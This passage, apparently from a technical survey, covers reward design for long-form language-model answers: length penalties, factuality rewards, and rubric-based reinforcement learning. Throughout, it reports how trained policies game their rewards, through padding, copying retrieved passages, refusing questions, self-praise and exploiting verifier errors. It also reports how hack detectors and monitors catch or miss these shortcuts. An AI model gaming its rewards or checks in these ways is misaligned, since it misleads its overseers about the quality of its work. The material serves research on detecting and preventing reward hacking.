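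That leaves a gap of about 15 percentage points between the best of these repairs and QGLAS. Adjusting the strength to each group probably explains part of the gap. With one fixed strength for all groups, QGLAS still preserved every sign but kept only 82.0% of the gain. Allowing bonuses for below-average responses reduced the share to 74.6%, and penalising long responses as well as rewarding short ones reduced it to 83.4%. Adding the bonus to the reward instead of the advantage reduced it to 87.9%, although this reversed only about 1% of signs.

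### Why GR³ lost quality in one paper and not in the other

Li and colleagues call GR³ lossless, yet it lost a quarter or more of the gain in the QGLAS experiments. Both papers tested Qwen3-4B with the same reward model, but much else was different:

| | GR³ paper, chat experiments | QGLAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | off | on |
| Training steps | 400 | 1,000 |
| Maximum response in training | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
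| GR³'s $\alpha$ in the main comparison | 0.00133 | 0.3 |
| Reference for the reward | a reference answer | the group's median score |
| Growth from training without length control, Qwen3-4B | 108% | 11% |
| Length under GR³ compared with the starting model, Qwen3-4B | 21% longer | 26% shorter |

The last two rows may matter most. In the GR³ paper, ordinary training had doubled the length of the answers, and GR³ removed most of that growth. In the QGLAS paper, there was little growth, so cutting the length by a third made the answers much shorter than the starting model's. Even the mildest GR³ setting in the QGLAS paper produced outputs 8% shorter than the starting model's. The two results are compatible if the growth was mostly padding and the cuts below the original length removed useful reasoning or detail.

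The change of reference may also have hurt GR³. When the reference is the group's median response, that response always gets a reward of 0.5, however much the policy improves. Quality differences therefore never shrink as they can against a fixed answer, and a penalty strong enough to control length acts from the start of training, while the policy is still learning to write better.

Even with the larger $\alpha$ of 0.6, at least 99.9% of groups satisfied the condition in Li and colleagues' calibration rule, yet GR³ kept only 45.4% of the quality gain. Protecting one hypothetical response of average length is evidently not enough to preserve the full quality gain under length control.

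## Factual long answers: precision against detail

GR³ and QGLAS penalize extra length. Shortening a factual answer usually removes information, while adding information creates more chances for error. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Coverage, or detail, is the amount of true information in it.

Suppose a user asks about the history of a hospital. One answer makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and another makes 40, of which 30 are true. A reward for precision favours the first answer, at 90% against 75%, and trains the policy to leave out doubtful claims. At the extreme, an answer with a single safe claim scores 100%. A reward for the number of true claims favours the second answer, by 30 to 9, and ignores its ten errors. The policy then gains from guessing, because wrong claims don't lower its score.

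### Meta's three-part reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta tried to balance precision and detail in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to reason before answering factual questions. They counted true claims with VeriScore, which uses language models to split a response into checkable claims and compare each one with Google search results. The original version took about two minutes per response, which was too slow for training. Running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

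If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in a response and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It discourages invented facts, but a policy could raise it by generating very few facts, since getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right.

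The second term rewards detail to block that shortcut. Because of the logarithm, the tenth supported claim adds about three times as much to this term as the thirty-first.

Rewarding detail in turn encourages padding with true but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to prevent such padding. The original Llama model answers the same question and judges whether the policy's answer is better than its own. If so, the policy gains $\mu$.

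The weight $\lambda$ determines which of the two hospital answers scores higher. The table leaves out the relevance term and uses natural logarithms:

| Score | 10 claims, 9 true | 40 claims, 30 true |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| True claims | 9 | 30 |
| Meta's reward, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Meta's reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Meta's reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.05 | 1.08 |

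The order switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.076, and relevance can also switch it. With $\mu = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues used, beating the original model's answer adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision in the first term. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward remains small in the advantage.

### What each term contributed

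The researchers trained a separate policy on each of several combinations of reward terms and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answer to the original model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
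| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with precision as the only reward raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although Chen and colleagues warn that such training tends to make answers less detailed. The 1 in the reward's denominator may be part of the reason. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.50, while ten true claims score 0.91 and forty score 0.98. An extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is higher than the answer's current score, so a policy that has become more accurate can gain by writing more.

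The second trained policy in the table had the highest precision and the second-most detail, but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Evidently, precision and detail can both improve while the answer gets worse. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have simply favoured long answers, since the two policies with the most supported claims both lost more often than they won.

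Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this version, with $\lambda$ set to zero, as their main model, so the detail term did not contribute to its 23% gain in supported claims over the original model.

Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 increased errors along with detail. The resulting policy made 52% more supported claims and 57% more unsupported ones than the main model. Precision hardly changed, but each answer contained about six more unsupported claims on average. The total number of unsupported claims per answer was still lower than in the original model's answers.

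Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of responses, reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers chose pairs whose responses differed in length by at most about 10%, because the more factual response tended to be shorter and DPO otherwise learned to write much shorter answers. This preserved the level of detail but not the overall quality. Most of the main model's advantage in win rate over DPO seems to come from the relevance term, since GRPO with precision alone reached a win rate of only 43.5%.

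*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a related problem with using VeriScore as a graded reward. Its training runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 because longer training would have lowered performance on tests of general usefulness.

The Meta results have other limits. In the biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims still lacked support. The evaluation used VeriScore, as the training reward did, though with different underlying models. The win rate, like the relevance reward, compares answers with the original model's. No one checked the facts by hand, which would have cost an estimated $4 per response.

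Two sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate how training changed the writing. The original model invented a deadly riot in 1839 and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. The trained model avoided such inventions, but it gave the address twice and filled space with safe remarks, such as that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties. Its answer is more trustworthy but rather bland, as one might expect from a reward that counts supported claims regardless of how interesting they are.

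### Scoring coverage against a list

Meta's detail term counts every supported claim equally. Another way to measure coverage is to decide beforehand what a good answer should contain. This method would give the Leon Wildes answer no credit for its facts about immigration law.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes its answer from passages found by a search. RioRAG, from *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), extracts key pieces of information, or "nuggets", from the retrieved documents and rewards answers that agree with them. It improved long answers on two benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that the language model that extracts the nuggets may pass on its own biases.

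*From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) introduces ProxyReward, a method for open-ended informative writing that uses question–answer pairs in place of nuggets. For example, a text about a hospital might need to let readers work out when the hospital opened and whom it first treated. Like RioRAG, the method needs no expert-written model answer, and different texts can answer the same questions.

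Both methods are meant to make answers more informative, which will often make them longer. A fixed list of facts at least limits how much length can help. Suppose the list has 20 facts, and the 10-claim hospital answer covers 8 of them (40%) while the 40-claim answer covers 16 (80%). Once an answer covers all 20, adding more text can't raise its coverage.

A reward for coverage alone does not penalize errors outside the list, so the longer answer's ten false claims lower its score only if they contradict a listed fact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how false claims can increase under medical rubrics. Coverage alone also does not penalize repetition, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, adds a penalty for excessive length and redundancy and a preference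 reward model for readability.

### Combining precision and coverage

A common way to combine precision $p$ and coverage $c$ is their harmonic mean, $2pc/(p+c)$, which is high only if both are high. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes customer-support models that still invented too much under this kind of reward. When coverage is low, the harmonic mean gives little incentive to improve precision. The researchers replaced it with a reward whose core is:

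$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

The short hospital answer has precision $p = 0.9$ and coverage $c = 0.4$. At these values, a small increase in coverage raises the harmonic mean five times as much as an equal increase in precision, which can reward the policy for adding claims even if some of them are false. Under the new formula, the two increases raise the score by nearly the same amount.

Precision now multiplies the whole core, so false claims reduce the credit for everything the answer covers. The longer answer still scores higher (0.65 against 0.52) because it covers twice as many of the listed facts.

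The final reward also used weighted rubrics instead of fixed rules. This change reduced the share of hallucinated answers to 8.1%, while the share that matched the customer's intent rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. A separate factor multiplied the reward by $(5000/T)^2$ for any run that generated more than 5,000 tokens in total, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so a 10,000-token run kept a quarter of its reward. The researchers retained this factor for the production model to discourage overlong and malformed outputs.

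### Copying as a route to high precision

A model that writes from retrieved passages can raise its precision without becoming more reliable, by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages support. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that have support, and $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, then:

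$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that copies nothing would have a precision of 0.88, and one that copies everything would have a precision of 0.98. Copying can therefore raise the score without making the model's own writing more accurate.

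Qwen3.5-9B was trained on this reward and tested on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. In the table, a sentence is empty if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often answers contain the expected facts.

| Training | Words per answer | Copied text | Refusals | Empty sentences | Reward | Expected facts |
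|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 87.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 98.9% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 92.0% | 20.2% |

Under plain GRPO, the answers shrank to about 14 words, mostly copied, and the reward came close to its maximum. Chen and colleagues warned about this collapse but did not see it in their precision-only run. Two differences may explain why it happened here. This reward gives a single supported sentence the maximum score, whereas Meta's gives a single supported claim 0.50. The Meta runs also had a KL penalty, and here the version with that penalty kept its answers at 60 words.

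Neither penalty solved the problem. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the policy refused to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. Each penalty discouraged one shortcut, while the main reward still favoured any sentence the checker would accept.

### A format penalty that increased copying

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, reports a case in which a penalty increased copying. Some automatic judges score answers built from retrieved documents without comparing them with a correct answer. Nagori trained models on lightweight, word-matching proxies for these judges' criteria. A controlled experiment tested all four combinations of a cleaning step and a saturating format penalty, which stops growing beyond a certain point, with six matched random seeds. With cleaning alone, the rate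 of verbatim copying was 0.27. Adding the format penalty raised it to 0.99.

This is likely because the penalty removed other ways of gaining reward but did not affect copying. A passage copied from a medical abstract is already well-formed prose, so it probably passes a format check, and its words overlap almost perfectly with the source.

Saturation could strengthen this effect. Once every response in a group receives the maximum penalty, the penalty cancels out of the advantages, as RLMR's deduction does when every response fails. Training then rewards copying as strongly as it would without a format penalty, but the policy has fewer alternatives.

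Nagori also tested models on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers. Counting only answers that a model stated itself, the policies from the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Accuracy was lost when a copied passage replaced the answer, but not when a policy stated its answer first and then copied, although this left the reader with extra text.

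A judge that checks only whether the documents support an answer would rate the copied passages as highly faithful. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used measure, also returned no score for 28–41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the original model. An average over the scored answers would therefore leave out many of the copied ones.

### Rewarding only the model's own sentences

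Pham and colleagues propose changing the main reward instead of adding another penalty. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds something beyond the question. The method also computes a separate advantage for each sentence by comparing that sentence with all the sentences in the group. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Of the copied sentences that it either reinforced or discouraged in their samples, it reinforced 72.0%, close to the 75.5% for supported sentences in the model's own words. Under the new method, a sentence without credit never gets a positive advantage.

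In tests of four models on five datasets, training reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. Two judge models rated the resulting answers about as highly overall as the original models' answers, and higher than those from every other training method tested.

The method gives no credit for a direct quotation, even where the exact wording matters, as it might in a legal answer. Its test for copying detects word-for-word matches of a minimum length, so a policy could presumably evade it by taking a sentence from the source and changing a few words.

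## Tests of over-optimisation when a rubric is the reward

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The verifier may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, then tested them with stronger judges that weren't used in training.

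### The verifiers and the panel

The policy in the four main runs was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt has a rubric of weighted criteria. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

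A negative weight marks a fault, such as inventing a symptom, and the response earns that weight by avoiding the fault. But the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used had only positive weights, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B). They had ranked candidate verifiers by how often each agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table also includes the least accurate candidate. "Wrong credit" is the share of all verdicts in which the verifier passed a criterion that the panel failed.

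| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credit, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The panel is a stronger reference than GPT-4o-mini but perhaps no stronger than GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong.

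### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts with its answers at the previous checkpoint. They call a criterion newly credited if the training verifier passes it now but failed it last time. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

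$N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and the sums run over all criteria and prompts. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member agrees with the verifier, so the measured rate should, if anything, be too low.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
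|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the credit the policy gained was credit that no panel member would have given. Using a larger policy did not solve the problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

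The rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at fooling the verifier. Suppose the first interval has 39 wrong credits and 61 sound ones, a rate of 39%. If a later interval also has 39 wrong credits but only 21 sound ones, because the policy has run out of easy improvements, the rate is 65%. The reward curves are more direct evidence of over-optimisation. In the weak-verifier medical run, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

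HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar curve. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed about level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that, on tasks outside the training distribution, rubric rewards can produce the rise and decline that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models.

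### How the verifiers erred

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models describe and sort the errors. They fell into three types, in fairly equal numbers. A criterion from one of the rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The example answers below are invented.

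- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution. The verifier passes it for the half that is there.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy. The verifier infers the explanation and gives credit for it.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that blood volume changes during pregnancy. This is the right topic, but not the required claim.

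The verifier's instructions were to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so unclear rules don't explain the first type of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training, so a better verifier seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

These errors also suggest that criteria combining several requirements are risky in a long-form rubric. For example, "Compares the cost of each flood defence and explains which is best value" contains at least two requirements, and a report that lists the costs without comparing them might still pass. Splitting the criterion would remove one way to get credit for meeting only part of it, but it would also give the policy more separate points to earn.

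### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

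$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is an answer that the policy wrote with rubric $C$ in its prompt, $x$ is the question, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the average is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.2. As the policy learns to write as though it had seen the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

Within each main run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score within 0.13% of the best, while stopping at the training reward's peak would have given one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. Running too long lowered the panel's score only slightly, but it also wasted computing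 time.

The signal is reliable only if the rubric is sound. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a designer relying on this signal would have continued. Yet judges who did not see the rubric thought the resulting policy was worse than the model before training.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

For this test, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training in two ways. When they marked the answers against the rubric, the medical policy trained with the strong verifier won on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, the original model won on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

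| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The pattern was the same for all three judges, and because the same models gave both sets of verdicts, weak judging can't explain the reversal. The declines were still smaller with a stronger verifier. In medicine, the overall decline was 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, apparently calculated separately from the table. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its own starting model.

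The judges without a rubric still had instructions that could favour shorter answers. They rated five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, which both penalise padding. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would get a lower mark. A reader might well want all of this from a medical answer, but judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

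### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics caused the decline because they mostly reward a response for containing something. A language model sorted nearly 13,000 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, such as listing three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, such as making no false medical statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than anticipating all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

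| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts included | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety advice included | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

With these weights, a policy still gains 0.08 in reward if it meets ten percentage points more of the presence-based criteria and ten points fewer of the absence-based ones. Stock safety advice improved most, probably because it is very easy to add.

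Average answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. When answers to a given prompt met more of the presence-based criteria, they tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria. The number of false claims therefore seems to have risen because the trained policy made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false. In Meta's factuality runs, a larger reward for detail similarly produced more errors at nearly the same precision.

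Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria to see whether the decline disappeared. They also did only one training run per setting and relied on model judges throughout.

Their HealthBench comparison doesn't fill the gap. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, which they suggest is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, with 22.5% of weight on absence. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

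### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the cause experimentally, using Qwen3 models and medical rubrics that usually have 20 to 30 criteria. It attributes the problem to adding up the marks, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important point by meeting easier criteria. In one example, a user writes only that their baby has a fever. The trained policy's answer is nearly 11,000 characters long and fails both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which warns against burying advice to seek emergency care.

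Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward then raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

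They retrained the policy with several changes, each on its own:

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Separate physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, credited only in complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary sum plus a criterion for staying on the question | 33.7 | 34.2 |
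| Ordinary sum with a strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss, so the wording of the criteria can't be the whole cause. But adding one missing criterion recovered nearly as much, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The added criterion closely matches what the physician criteria test, so its benefit may look larger than it is. Both faults still probably contribute, and neither change brought the policy close to its original score.

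Ordinary constraints helped less. Halving the response limit shortened answers by 42% but recovered almost none of the loss. All these runs also had a length penalty, but it began only at 4,096 tokens, and the trained policy's average answer, at about 11,700 characters, was probably well below that. The KL penalty protected the policy mainly by stopping it from learning, much as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a KL penalty, a quarter as strong, and it did not prevent the decline.

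### CHERRL: hacks with a known cause

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a verifier has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that plants a known bias in the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

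A judge model scores the response against the rubric from 0 to 1, giving $J_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can track each part separately. Two of the researchers also scored samples by hand, and their scores differed from $J_{\text{clean}}$ by 0.095 on average.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts from a dataset called VerInstruct and on medical prompts from HealthBench. For each dataset, they planted four biases in separate runs: towards particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus made up a clear part of the average reward and the feature was common in high-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

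| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm closing phrases | step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | words such as "feel free" | step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | words such as "empower" | step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | three-part format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |

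The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means no association. Hacks generally appeared earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a harmless habit along with the good answers that contain it, until the habit is common enough for the policy to exploit the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the idea fits what happened with length in early preference training, where longer answers were often better at first.

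The two runs without hacking rewarded warm phrases in VerInstruct and the fixed format in HealthBench. Both features were rare in those settings, so the policy may not have had time to discover them. Short training runs may therefore miss hacking. A run of 150 or 200 steps, as in LongWriter-Zero and ACE-RL, would have ended before three of the six hacks began, although step counts aren't directly comparable between set-ups.

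Self-praise did the most damage in medicine, where the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. Because self-praise appeared only after a delay, a designer who checked only the first few hundred steps for notes of self-approval, like those in the ACE-RL and RLMR samples, could miss the point at which training begins to favour them.

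### Finding the start of a hack

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find the start of each hack from the training logs, without seeing the clean score or the planted bias. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares answers from different checkpoints, generates a hypothesis about what has changed, and runs small programs to count how often the suspected feature appears. It detected all six hacks and estimated their starting points with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps.

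Simpler monitors that examined a few answers at each of 16 checkpoints missed three of the six, whether or not they were given the reward. A warm closing phrase is unremarkable in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

The agent was better at estimating when a hack began than at explaining it. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, its estimate was off by just seven steps, but it attributed the hack to padding with commentary about the answer itself. Because all six logs contained a hack, the comparison also doesn't show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a healthy run. A planted bias gives a fixed bonus for one recognisable feature, whereas a real verifier may have many weaker, overlapping biases.

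### Essays and stories

Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a policy on essays or stories. CHERRL's hacked policies scored 3.3 to 4.0 on WritingBench, below the original model's 4.5, but the policies trained without a planted bias also scored lower than the original, at 4.1 and 4.4. Mahmoud and colleagues limited responses to 2,000 tokens, fewer than many long-form tasks require.

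Verifier error probably carries over to long writing, and may be worse there. ACE-RL's verifier was Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly credited about a third of criteria in the Scale AI tests. ACE-RL used different instructions and allowed half marks, so its verifier's error rate could be lower, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison of the verifier's judgements with those of a stronger model.

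The decline in overall quality may not carry over. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies on four subjects and had two judge models compare each with the original model, without a rubric. The judges' instructions again discouraged unnecessary length. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the trained policy won:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
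|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% |
| Writing | 100% | 98.6% |

On writing tasks, using the ordinary sum of criteria as the reward improved the policy by almost any measure. Its WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and its score for staying on the task, suiting the reader and avoiding repetition rose by 16 points, although the same score fell in the other three subjects. The researchers leave the reason open. Merely naming an item added almost nothing to the score under the writing rubrics, which removes one easy exploit, but adding unrequested material raised it nearly as much as in medicine. The original model's texts may have been so thin that more material improved them.

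Over-optimisation does occur in fiction, however. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the grader and Claude Opus 4.1 in the role of a human expert. The expert's score rose, then fell within a few hundred steps. Even at its best, the policy achieved only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. A rubric written from the expert's feedback and revised over several rounds raised this to as much as 35%, but the policy still over-optimised against it, and in later rounds the grader's scores were close to their maximum. Training directly on the expert's scores also failed eventually, when the stories became too alike.

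Stronger graders may not prevent this in fiction as reliably as they did in medicine. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against judges that pick the better of two stories without a rubric. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories, rated the results. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons they produced policies with lower peak ratings than judges that answered at once. With one reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 Elo and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Choosing judges by their accuracy before training, as Mahmoud and colleagues chose their verifiers, would have led to the wrong choice in most of these cases.

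These declines are compatible with the good writing results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which compared the trained writing policies with the original model, not with their own earlier checkpoints. A policy can decline from its best checkpoint and still write much better than it did before training.

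## Changing the criteria during training

A rubric becomes less useful as the policy learns to meet its criteria. Once every rollout for a prompt meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the advantages. Qualities the rubric leaves out never affect the advantages, and policies exploit such gaps.

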